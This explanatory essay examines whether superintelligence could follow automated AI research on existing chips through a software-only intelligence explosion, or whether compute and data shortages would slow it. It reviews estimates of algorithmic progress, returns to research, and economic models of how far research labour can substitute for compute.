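# Does going from AGI to superintelligence require more computing hardware, and how does the answer change the timeline?

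## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the intellectual work of skilled humans. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build AGI in the coming decade, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop after AGI.

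Part of the debate about that later period is whether superintelligence could follow AGI on the chips already installed, or only after a buildout, in which companies add chips, data centres and the power to run them. The question is about what happens once AGI exists, whenever that is, so someone who expects AGI in 2060 can hold any of the possible answers. The answer matters for timing because a company can apply a better training method within months, whereas a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

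### The three dates

Forecasters disagree about when the gap between AGI and superintelligence starts, though they often write as if they agreed. The question also involves a third event, automated AI research, which is the point at which AI does all the research and engineering that improves AI. From then on, AI progress no longer depends on human researchers. The gap that matters for hardware is the time from automated AI research to superintelligence.

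Automated AI research could come before or after AGI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI research may be automated before most other jobs, because it is mostly digital work with clear measures of success and AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. But if the bar for AGI is low, automated AI research could come well after it. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for AGI at roughly the median human on most cognitive tasks, and the median human cannot do frontier AI research. They set a much higher bar for superintelligence, which must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

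Different definitions of AGI can make forecasters seem to disagree when they don't. Two forecasters might both expect median-level AI in 2028, automated AI research in 2031 and superintelligence in 2033 (the years are invented). If one calls the 2028 system AGI and the other reserves the word for the 2031 system, the first will report five years between AGI and superintelligence and the second will report two. A reader might wrongly conclude that the first expects a large hardware buildout in between and the second expects hardly any.

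### What AI companies use chips for

Compute means computing power, either the stock of chips or the number of operations they perform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a wider definition that includes software and infrastructure. The narrower definition works better here because answering the question requires separating the contribution of chips from that of software.

AI companies use compute in three ways. Training compute is used to train the main model. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas at various scales before a company commits to a large training run. Inference compute is used to run finished models for customers or the company's own staff.

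The final training run, which produces a named model, takes a small part of a developer's R&D compute budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put its share at 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they combined spending disclosed in stock-market filings with estimates of the compute behind each released model, and got 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, and models that were never released. These are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the operations performed is probably somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

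OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025 and the other half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the 2024 proportions still held, only about a twentieth of the company's total compute went into final training runs.

All of these uses draw on the same chips, and they would compete more intensely once AI does the research, because the researchers would then also run on inference compute. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten either way. They divide the number of tokens (word fragments) OpenAI can generate in a day, on the order of 10 trillion, by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would need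 no more compute to run than today's models, and that none of OpenAI's capacity goes to customers.

Those 20 million AI researchers would still have to share the chips set aside for training and experiments. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in total at the end of 2025 (an H100 is an Nvidia AI chip used as a common unit). Half of that would be about one chip for every 23 AI researchers. A human staff of 2,000 would have more than 400 chips each. Whether such a large workforce could make up for limited experiments by thinking more is one of the main points in dispute.

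### Effective compute

Software progress covers every gain in AI capability that does not come from using more compute, such as better training methods, better data and better ways of using a finished model. Researchers compare it with hardware progress by asking how much less compute a given level of capability requires than it used to. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

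If a company has 4 times as many chips as it had a year ago and its software is 3 times as efficient, its effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. It can now train a model that, with last year's software, would have required 12 times last year's chips.

If the stock of chips stays fixed, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 in the first year rather than 12, and by a factor of 9 after two years rather than 144. At that pace, software alone takes about two years and three months to produce the 12-fold growth that software and hardware together produce in one year. Genewein and colleagues use similar annual growth factors: about 1.5 for hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. These multiply to 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, while ten years of algorithmic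 gains alone would multiply it by about 59,000.

This arithmetic treats the factors as independent, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that some software gains may appear only as models grow. Effective compute also does not distinguish between running more AI systems and building more capable ones. As Chan and colleagues explain, a gain in inference efficiency lets a company run more copies of a system at the same level, while a gain in training efficiency lets it train a more capable system on the same chips. They say it is unclear how a single measure should weigh the two gains. Superintelligence, at least in the sense of a system that surpasses the best individuals, depends more directly on the gain in training efficiency.

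### How fast software improves

If the stock of chips stays fixed, growth can come only from software, so the yearly rate of software growth matters a great deal. *The Closing Window* (2026), in a discussion of how governments might restrain advanced AI, reports that published estimates of this rate range from 3 to 60 times a year.

The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. It studies pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) restates its finding that, across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under 3 each year.

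Ho also co-wrote, with Denain and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single scale of capability and measures efficiency gains along it. The combined scale helps track long trends, because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The paper's main method gives a gain of about 6× a year, while two alternative methods give 10× and 20×.

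The highest figures come from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it tracks how the minimum training compute needed to reach that level fell over time. The median decline across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

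| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval, recalculated on newer data) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× across model families |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing capability, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80% interval around an overall guess of 20×) |

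Much of the spread arises because the estimates cover different things. Catching up with a capability that someone has already demonstrated is easier than reaching a new one. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. According to Ho's survey of these estimates, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the larger model's training compute. The higher figures also include more of post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful one, where companies have recently made large gains.

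For superintelligence, the relevant rate of algorithmic progress is the rate at the frontier, since there is no superintelligent model to copy. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* distinguishes frontier progress from catching up and claims to measure only catching up. Frontier progress is harder to observe because measuring it would require knowing how well last year's methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them.

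The data are also thin. In MIRI's analysis, the rate for individual capability levels varies from about 2 times a year to about 30,000. A commenter on the post took this as a sign that the method was unreliable and suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the weighted average from about 60 to 44 and left the median at 16, and the commenter withdrew that objection. The commenter still thought the method was too sensitive to small choices, but agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catching up. The commenter also objected that newer models often reason at length before they answer, so some of the compute they save in training may be needed for inference instead.

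Developers also differ in how much compute they need for the same capability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes a 7.5-fold gain over its study period to improvements that developers share, but finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others. A statistical model that assumes all developers have equally good software can therefore be badly wrong. Epoch AI reports a criticism by Parker Whitfill, who has published his own estimate, that this assumption might have led one of Ho's papers to overstate the growth rate by as much as ninefold.

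Ho's best guess is that software improvements, including post-training, multiply effective compute by about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. For frontier work, 3 to 10 times a year seems a defensible working range, with a real chance that the true rate lies outside it. On fixed chips, a thousandfold gain in effective compute would take a little over six years at 3 times a year and three years at 10. Both figures assume that software keeps improving at its recent pace, without any acceleration from automated research.

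### Good's argument and the three views

The idea that such an acceleration might occur is usually traced to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines", leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

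Good's argument is about design and leaves open whether the better machine is a new program for the same computer or a new computer. The difference is large because someone has to manufacture a new computer before it can design anything. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides Good's loop by what the AI improves. When AI improves software, the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. When AI improves chip design, factories must adopt the design and produce a new stock of chips, which takes many months. When AI and robots increase the number of chips produced, they must first build new factories, which takes years.

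Writers hold three main views about which of these delays stand between automated AI research and superintelligence. The first is that better software on existing chips is enough, because automated researchers would improve the software so quickly that superintelligence would arrive before new hardware could make much difference. The second is that computing power will run short, because experiments and training runs need chips that more thinking can't replace. The third is that new hardware will arrive fast enough to matter, because companies are already expanding their stock of chips and AI could speed up the design and production of more.

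## The view that better software on existing chips is enough

Once AI does the research, better software lets an AI company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the chips it already owns, without hiring more people. Those researchers can then improve the software again. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this loop could be strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which would be a software-only intelligence explosion.

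Eth and Davidson, like Chan and colleagues, expect the loop to start with millions of AI researchers, but they base their estimate on the chips used for training, which could afterwards run many copies of the finished model. The first systems to match human experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts. But Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to shrink this handicap soon after automation. They assume that software efficiency doubles about every six months with human researchers, and roughly guess that it would then double every month or two.

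A single boost of that kind would not be an explosion. Researchers tend to find the easier improvements first, so each further doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Progress keeps accelerating only if the workforce grows faster than the amount of work each doubling takes.

### When progress accelerates

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary company with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. The doubling after that takes 4.5 papers, which four researchers write in just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings follow. If instead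 the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

Which of these cases applies depends on the returns to software research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research to date doubles. If S is software efficiency and R is the total research to date, then S = R^r in suitable units. At r = 2, doubling the total research makes software four times as efficient. At r = 0.5, doubling software efficiency takes four times the total research.

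For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The researchers are themselves software on a fixed number of chips, so the research they do each month is proportional to S and doubles whenever S does. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
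|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |

The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling takes twice as much work as the last but the workforce has also doubled, so every doubling takes the same time. Above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, and each doubling is shorter than the last. Taken literally, the formula then gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time (about nine months at r = 1.2, if the first takes a month). In practice, software would approach physical limits, and r would fall to zero.

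If r is below 1, progress slows over time, but it can still be fast for a while after automation. If r is 0.8 and the first doubling takes one month, software would become more than 100 times as efficient in the first year and improve about another eightfold in the second. For r = 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate a roughly 30-fold gain in the first year, which they think may be comparable to the recent yearly growth from software and hardware together. The first-year gain also depends on how fast progress is at the start.

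Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as a doubling if it raises AI's research output by as much as running twice as many copies would. This puts better researchers and more researchers on the same scale, which keeps the mathematics simple. But it also makes r harder to measure, because someone has to judge how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe r for AI that does all of its own research. The available estimates are based on research done by humans, and compare how much software improved in a field with how much research went into it. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives such estimates for five areas of software and, for comparison, the US economy.

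| Field and period | Measure of improvement | Measure of research | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess, 2013–2024 | Compute needed for a given playing strength | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Training compute needed (halves every 9 months) | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Training data needed (halves every 11 months) | Authors of papers | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
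| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Compute needed (halves every 2 years) | Authors of papers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Compute needed (halves every 6.3 years) | Authors of papers | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| US economy, 1948–2014 | Productivity | Number of researchers | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Reinforcement learning trains AI by trial and reward, SAT solvers look for values that make a logical formula true, and linear programming finds the best plan under linear constraints.

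Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish, a free chess program, has public records of its playing strength after each update and of the tests its developers run each day, which gave Erdil and colleagues 255 measurements of efficiency. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but fitting a full model to the same data gives 0.83, so the choice of method matters a lot. The simple division works best when both quantities grow at steady rates, and it is often the only method that the data in other fields would allow.

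For the other four areas of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period. They combined it with deliberately vague starting assumptions, so the intervals are wide. The estimate for SAT solvers is the only one whose interval lies entirely above 1, but the evidence behind it is thin. Its two-year figure combines a remark in another paper's abstract, that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, with the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware.

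The low figure for the US economy is weak evidence too. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity over the period, at least as they measured it. An estimate of r only makes sense if research input drives the improvement. There is statistical evidence that it does in chess, but the direction of influence is uncertain, since developers may put more effort into a program when improvements look easy to find.

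People who use these numbers disagree about which to trust. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, by the same researchers, gives most weight to chess because its data are best. It concludes that the evidence for a software-only explosion is not strong, but allows that r could well exceed 1. Eth and Davidson put more weight on computer vision because it is closer to the methods behind frontier AI, and they report that unpublished work at Epoch AI suggested an r at least as high for language models. Both choices have merit, but Stockfish is unlike a general AI system, and the vision estimate rests on one average growth rate. The vision estimate also measures the efficiency of training, whereas the simple version of the loop needs gains in the efficiency of running AI researchers.

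All five software estimates cover periods when computers were also improving, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the larger experiments that better hardware made possible. Epoch AI notes that software and hardware have improved at similar rates, which might mean that software progress depends on hardware progress. If so, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips than in the historical record.

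### Adjusting r for automated research

Applying the historical estimates to automated AI research therefore requires adjusting them. Eth and Davidson raise the figure to account for gains in capability and post-training, which the vision data leave out, and get a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the stock of chips would stay fixed.

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 for computer vision and double it to 2.8, because a company can use more efficient training to build better AI researchers as well as more of them. The factor of two is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. They then raise the figure to about 4 to account for improvements in post-training.

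The remaining steps lower r. Davidson and Houlden think it would fall to about 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing. Researchers would also lose the chance to discover methods that work only on larger hardware than anyone had used before. To allow for this, Davidson and Houlden use OpenAI's measurement of the fall in compute needed to train image recognition models to a fixed level of performance. By that measure, efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in Epoch AI's estimate, so they multiply r by 9/16, which gives 1.7. Finally, they expect human researchers and early AI systems to use up some of the easier improvements before full automation, which lowers r to 1.2.

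The result is only slightly above the dividing line, and changing some of the judgements behind it, such as the allowance for experiments, could move it below. Elsewhere in the same model, Davidson and Houlden attribute half of software progress to thinking and half to experiments. If experiment compute had been growing as fast as the number of researchers, removing that growth would halve r from 4 to 2, and the later steps would then bring it to about 0.8. They prefer a smaller cut because they think the most informative experiments are about as large as a frontier training run. Companies have not been able to run more experiments of that size, because frontier runs grew along with the supply of compute.

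*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a less favourable view. It uses growth rates from AI companies as a proxy and gives compute about two-thirds of the weight in producing research. That cuts the returns to thinking alone by a factor of about three, to below 1. The post proposes trials that could test this weighting by randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers.

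Given this uncertainty, Davidson and Houlden use a range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, rather than the single figure of 1.2. They assume a log-uniform distribution, so r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. This implies a chance of just under 60% that r exceeds 1 when AI takes over the research.

### Simulating the first year

Forethought's simulation uses that range to ask how much progress would follow. It starts when AI can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each of which thinks 30 times as fast as a human. Compute stays constant from then on. Three uncertain quantities drive most of the results:

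- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves immediately after automation, compared with 2020–2024. It ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to software research, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the limits of software is how much more efficient training could become before no further gains are possible. It ranges from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

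Each time software doubles, r falls by a fixed amount, reaching zero at the limit. At the median values, r drops below 1 after software has covered about a sixth of the distance to that limit, so progress accelerates at first and then slows down.

The simulation also includes a fourth, less important quantity for how much adding parallel researchers speeds up progress. At the median setting, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by only 23%, because the researchers would partly duplicate each other's work and would have no more chips for experiments. With this quantity included, the dividing line stays at r = 1, but the pace changes more gradually. At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last, compared with 0.71 in the simple formula, and at r = 1.2 it takes 0.97 times as long.

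The range for the initial speed-up is mostly a matter of judgement. In an earlier survey, five AI researchers gave overall estimates that imply software progress about 10 times as fast. Their separate estimates for each source of improvement imply about 28 times. A simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be conservative, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier gains. Measurements at AI companies so far cover only partial automation, so they can't settle the figure.

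They report the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting both compute and software. They attribute half of recent progress to each, so three years of overall progress from software alone would take six years' worth of software improvement.

| Progress at the recent pace | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

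Forethought rounds the one-year figures to about 60% and 20%. Three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute. About three years separated GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, from the model behind the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden expect three more years of progress to produce AI well beyond human level in many broad fields, because the starting point would be AI that already matches top experts in AI research.

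These one-year results depend less on r than one might expect from the debate about it. If software progress kept its initial pace, three years of progress in one year would require an initial speed-up of at least 6, and ten years would require at least 20. Under Davidson and Houlden's distribution for the speed-up, the chances of those values are about 60% and 17%, almost exactly what the full simulation gives, because runs in which progress accelerates and runs in which it slows down roughly cancel out. The value of r matters more for the most abrupt outcomes. At a constant pace, the chance of three years of progress within four months would be about 21%, compared with 41% in the full simulation, and ten years within four months would be impossible.

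Someone who accepts all the claims about r but expects automated researchers to speed up software progress only threefold at first should give much less than a 60% chance of three years of progress happening in one year. An initial 15-fold speed-up, however, would probably be enough to produce that much progress even if r were somewhat below 1.

Davidson and Houlden tried two variations. In one, companies had to use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, so that retraining would not hold up faster research. The results hardly changed. In the other, AI took over research gradually over about five years, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. But they also assumed a higher r and more room for improvement in that version, because it starts at an earlier point. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say readers should take at most one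 significant figure seriously.

Even so, it is more cautious than the best-known earlier version of the argument. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He estimated that algorithms improve by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a decade of progress would be five or more orders of magnitude, or at least 100,000-fold. Davidson and Houlden count a tenfold increase in effective compute as one year of overall progress, so this would be about five years of overall progress in one year. Aschenbrenner thought this was probable, while the later simulation puts the chance somewhere between 18% and 57%, without assuming any growth in compute.

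### Whether data would run short

AI companies also need data, and some sceptics expect it to run short before compute does. Current language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever processes. Tom Reed, formerly of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI research consists of many skills people learn through experience, such as judging which ideas are promising or running very large computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done. He expects that collecting such data and learning to use it will lengthen the transition by several years.

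Companies already face a version of this problem. Much of their recent training takes place in artificial environments where a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds these environments, told the publication Transformer that the supply of human experts limits how fast developers can make good environments, and that they produce "slop" if they hurry.

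Davidson replied to the data objection in an article for Forethought. He accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, but the gap between automated AI research and superintelligence would then start later, not necessarily last longer. He argues that once research is automated, the loop does not need an ever-larger supply of data. Forecasts of a software-only explosion extrapolate gains in software efficiency, which reduce the need for data as well as for compute. Researchers can also reuse the same data from one experiment to the next.

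Improving the software does require better data, and Davidson expects this to cause some delay. Companies can now improve their training data by paying experts to demonstrate their work or by building tasks around existing software. Once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and training its successor on the result. AI systems also understand current research methods partly because people have written millions of explanations and examples of them, but a method an AI system had just invented would have none. The system might therefore be below human level at using its own discoveries until it had generated enough practice material.

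Davidson thinks that both problems would slow every step, but that each step would still be shorter than the last. For example, without data problems, AI might take four months to become somewhat superhuman and one more month to become superintelligent. If data problems made everything take 50% longer, those steps would take six months and a month and a half. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

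Superintelligence also requires breadth, so an AI system that excels only at AI research would not qualify. Davidson argues that learning methods transfer between fields far better than trained models do. A model trained on chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, mastered both games with the same learning method. Automated researchers could therefore develop a method that learns from little data, test it on varied digital tasks, and apply it to other work. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded what they did for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, but Davidson expects competition to lead most of them to do so.

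The reply is convincing about the quantity of data but less so about its quality, because it relies on data problems slowing every step by about the same proportion. If good examples become harder to create and check as AI moves further beyond human experts, later steps would slow more than earlier ones, which amounts to a lower r. Davidson considers a model with the opposite effect, in which the slowdown from exhausting human expertise ends once AI has passed it. There is no direct evidence for either possibility. He also acknowledges that much of the measured progress in software may have come from better data. To the extent that this data drew on human expertise, the historical record overstates how quickly software would improve without that expertise.

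Timing is another weak point, because the learning method that needs little data would be a product of the explosion and so unavailable in its early stages. One reader of Davidson's article suggested that AI may be unable to sustain good research judgement in a fast-changing field until it learns about as efficiently as humans do. In that case, researchers would have to develop the efficient learning method before the acceleration could begin. Davidson says it is unclear how much more efficiently language models now learn from data than they used to.

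Davidson considers a related problem more serious, and he classes it as a shortage of compute. Some new methods help only in models trained with more compute and data than their predecessors. If software improved half as fast without growth in training compute, r would be half as large, which he says "could very plausibly block" a software-only explosion. The estimate of 1.2 already includes a reduction of nearly that size, from 3 to 1.7, but that reduction is based on comparing two studies of image recognition.

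## The view that computing power will run short

Sceptics of a software-only explosion think AI companies are already short of compute and that automating research would make the shortage worse. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that these companies are limited by chips for experiments rather than by the number of researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would move about five times faster with ten times the compute.

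Machine learning researchers usually can't predict whether a change to a model's design or training will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. More researchers, or faster ones, would think of more changes to test but would have the same chips to test them on.

Suppose 20 million AI researchers, the number Chan and colleagues think OpenAI could run, replaced a human staff of 2,000 and shared the same chips. Each would have a ten-thousandth of a human's share. If each proposed one experiment a day, and each experiment needed a human's share of the chips for a day, only one proposal in 10,000 could run. The extra researchers would help mainly by improving the experiments that did run.

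The AI researchers would also use up chips. One participant in the discussion under the Inference Magazine article points out that, in the extreme case, a company would use all its compute to think of experiments and have none left to run them.

Sceptics accept that AI researchers would use the chips better, but they expect the benefit to fade. They argue that once a company has made its experiments as efficient as it can, each new idea will still take more experiments than the last, so progress on a fixed stock of chips will slow. Davidson, who disagrees with them, sets out their reasoning in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (April 2025).

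The evidence for this view is mostly indirect. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* compares several fields of software and reports that AI has had both the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, each at about 3 to 4 times a year. We would expect this if experiments drive discoveries. But the number of AI researchers also grew quickly over those years, and companies buy more chips when progress is good, so the correlation can't show how far thinking could replace experiments. Epoch AI adds that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without a dramatic acceleration. It wrote this before AI systems were writing most of the code at AI companies, as Chan and colleagues report they now do.

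MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) trail the leading companies and can learn a good deal from other companies' published work. Yet they still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A company still seems to need most of the testing even when it knows what worked elsewhere.

### Experiments and training runs

A shortage of experiment compute slows the discovery of better methods, while a shortage of training compute slows their use, because a company still has to train a large model with them. A company could have either shortage without the other. Its researchers might find excellent methods in tiny experiments but lack the compute for a larger training run, or they might have enough compute for the run but no tested ideas to use in it.

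With a fixed stock of chips, the next model can use more effective compute than the last only if the software becomes more efficient, the training run lasts longer, or the run uses a larger share of the chips. The gain from a larger share is limited. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, so moving all the R&D chips to final runs would give those runs about ten times as much compute. But this would stop all other research, and the company could do it only once.

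Training runs also take time, currently three months or more for the largest. Chan and colleagues say companies could get around this by continuing to improve the same model through post-training, or by using gains in efficiency to reach a given level of capability with less training. They say it is unclear how far either could go. If a company uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner, it can't also use all of that gain to train a better model.

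Some models of the intelligence explosion leave out shortages of training compute and experiment compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes only the inference compute that runs the AI researchers, and 49% of its simulations produce an explosion. The paper states that it does not describe when either shortage could prevent an explosion, so the 49% is too high if either is serious.

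### Why self-improvement might lose force

In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March essay in his newsletter Interconnects AI, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI already speeds up AI research but expects the effect to weaken with each round of improvement. An intelligence explosion requires that models can keep improving their successors, that each improvement is larger than the last, and that the process doesn't become less efficient. Lambert thinks friction undermines all three conditions, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

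Part of the friction arises because AI can automate only a narrow range of work. AI agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, but people don't always find a model with a lower error more useful. Lambert thinks the best researchers stand out by making many improvements work together. He thinks more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other tasks.

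Adding more agents also brings repetition and waste. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, the computer science rule that the speedup from extra workers is limited by the part of a job that can't be split up. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, even unlimited help makes it at most ten times faster. Companies will also keep human leaders in charge of allocating billions of dollars' worth of compute, though Lambert considers this a minor source of delay.

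He does expect large gains from AI that writes code and keeps chips busier, because companies could then run more and larger experiments. But he sees these as fixed improvements with no equally simple next step. They would bring a few years of rapid progress, perhaps enough to produce AI that could replace most remote workers, but "not enough for a fast takeoff".

Lambert is writing about the next few years, in companies where AI still lacks the judgement of the best researchers. AI will have acquired that judgement by the time it does all AI research, so the current lack of it delays the start of the gap between automated research and superintelligence without necessarily lengthening it. Automation has also moved quickly since he wrote. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of the company's R&D work largely on its own in March 2026, with people giving only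 broad oversight, and 26% by August. Even after full automation, however, the limits on working in parallel would remain. For example, adding more AI researchers would not shorten an experiment that has to train for a month.

### A formula for the shortage

Economists use a standard formula to describe how well one input can replace another. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

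where L is research labour, K is compute and Y is the pace of software progress. All three are multiples of their present values, so each equals 1 today. The weight α describes how much compute matters at present: a 1% increase in chips raises the pace by α%.

The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily labour can replace compute, and it sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is above 0, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1 − α), so extra labour always helps, though by less and less. If ρ is below 0, the inputs are complements, and a fixed amount of compute caps the pace however much labour is added.

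Davidson sets K = 1 and α = 0.5. If ρ = −0.2, then with 1,000 times the labour, L^ρ is 1,000^(−0.2), or about 0.25. The bracket is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.63, and raising it to the power of −5 gives a pace of about 10. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero and the bracket approaches 0.5, so the ceiling on the pace is 0.5^(−5) = 32.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10× labour | Pace with 1,000× labour | Pace with 100,000× labour | Ceiling |
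|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson understands that economists' estimates of ρ in other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI cites US manufacturing, where one study estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI argues that this much complementarity would stop a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

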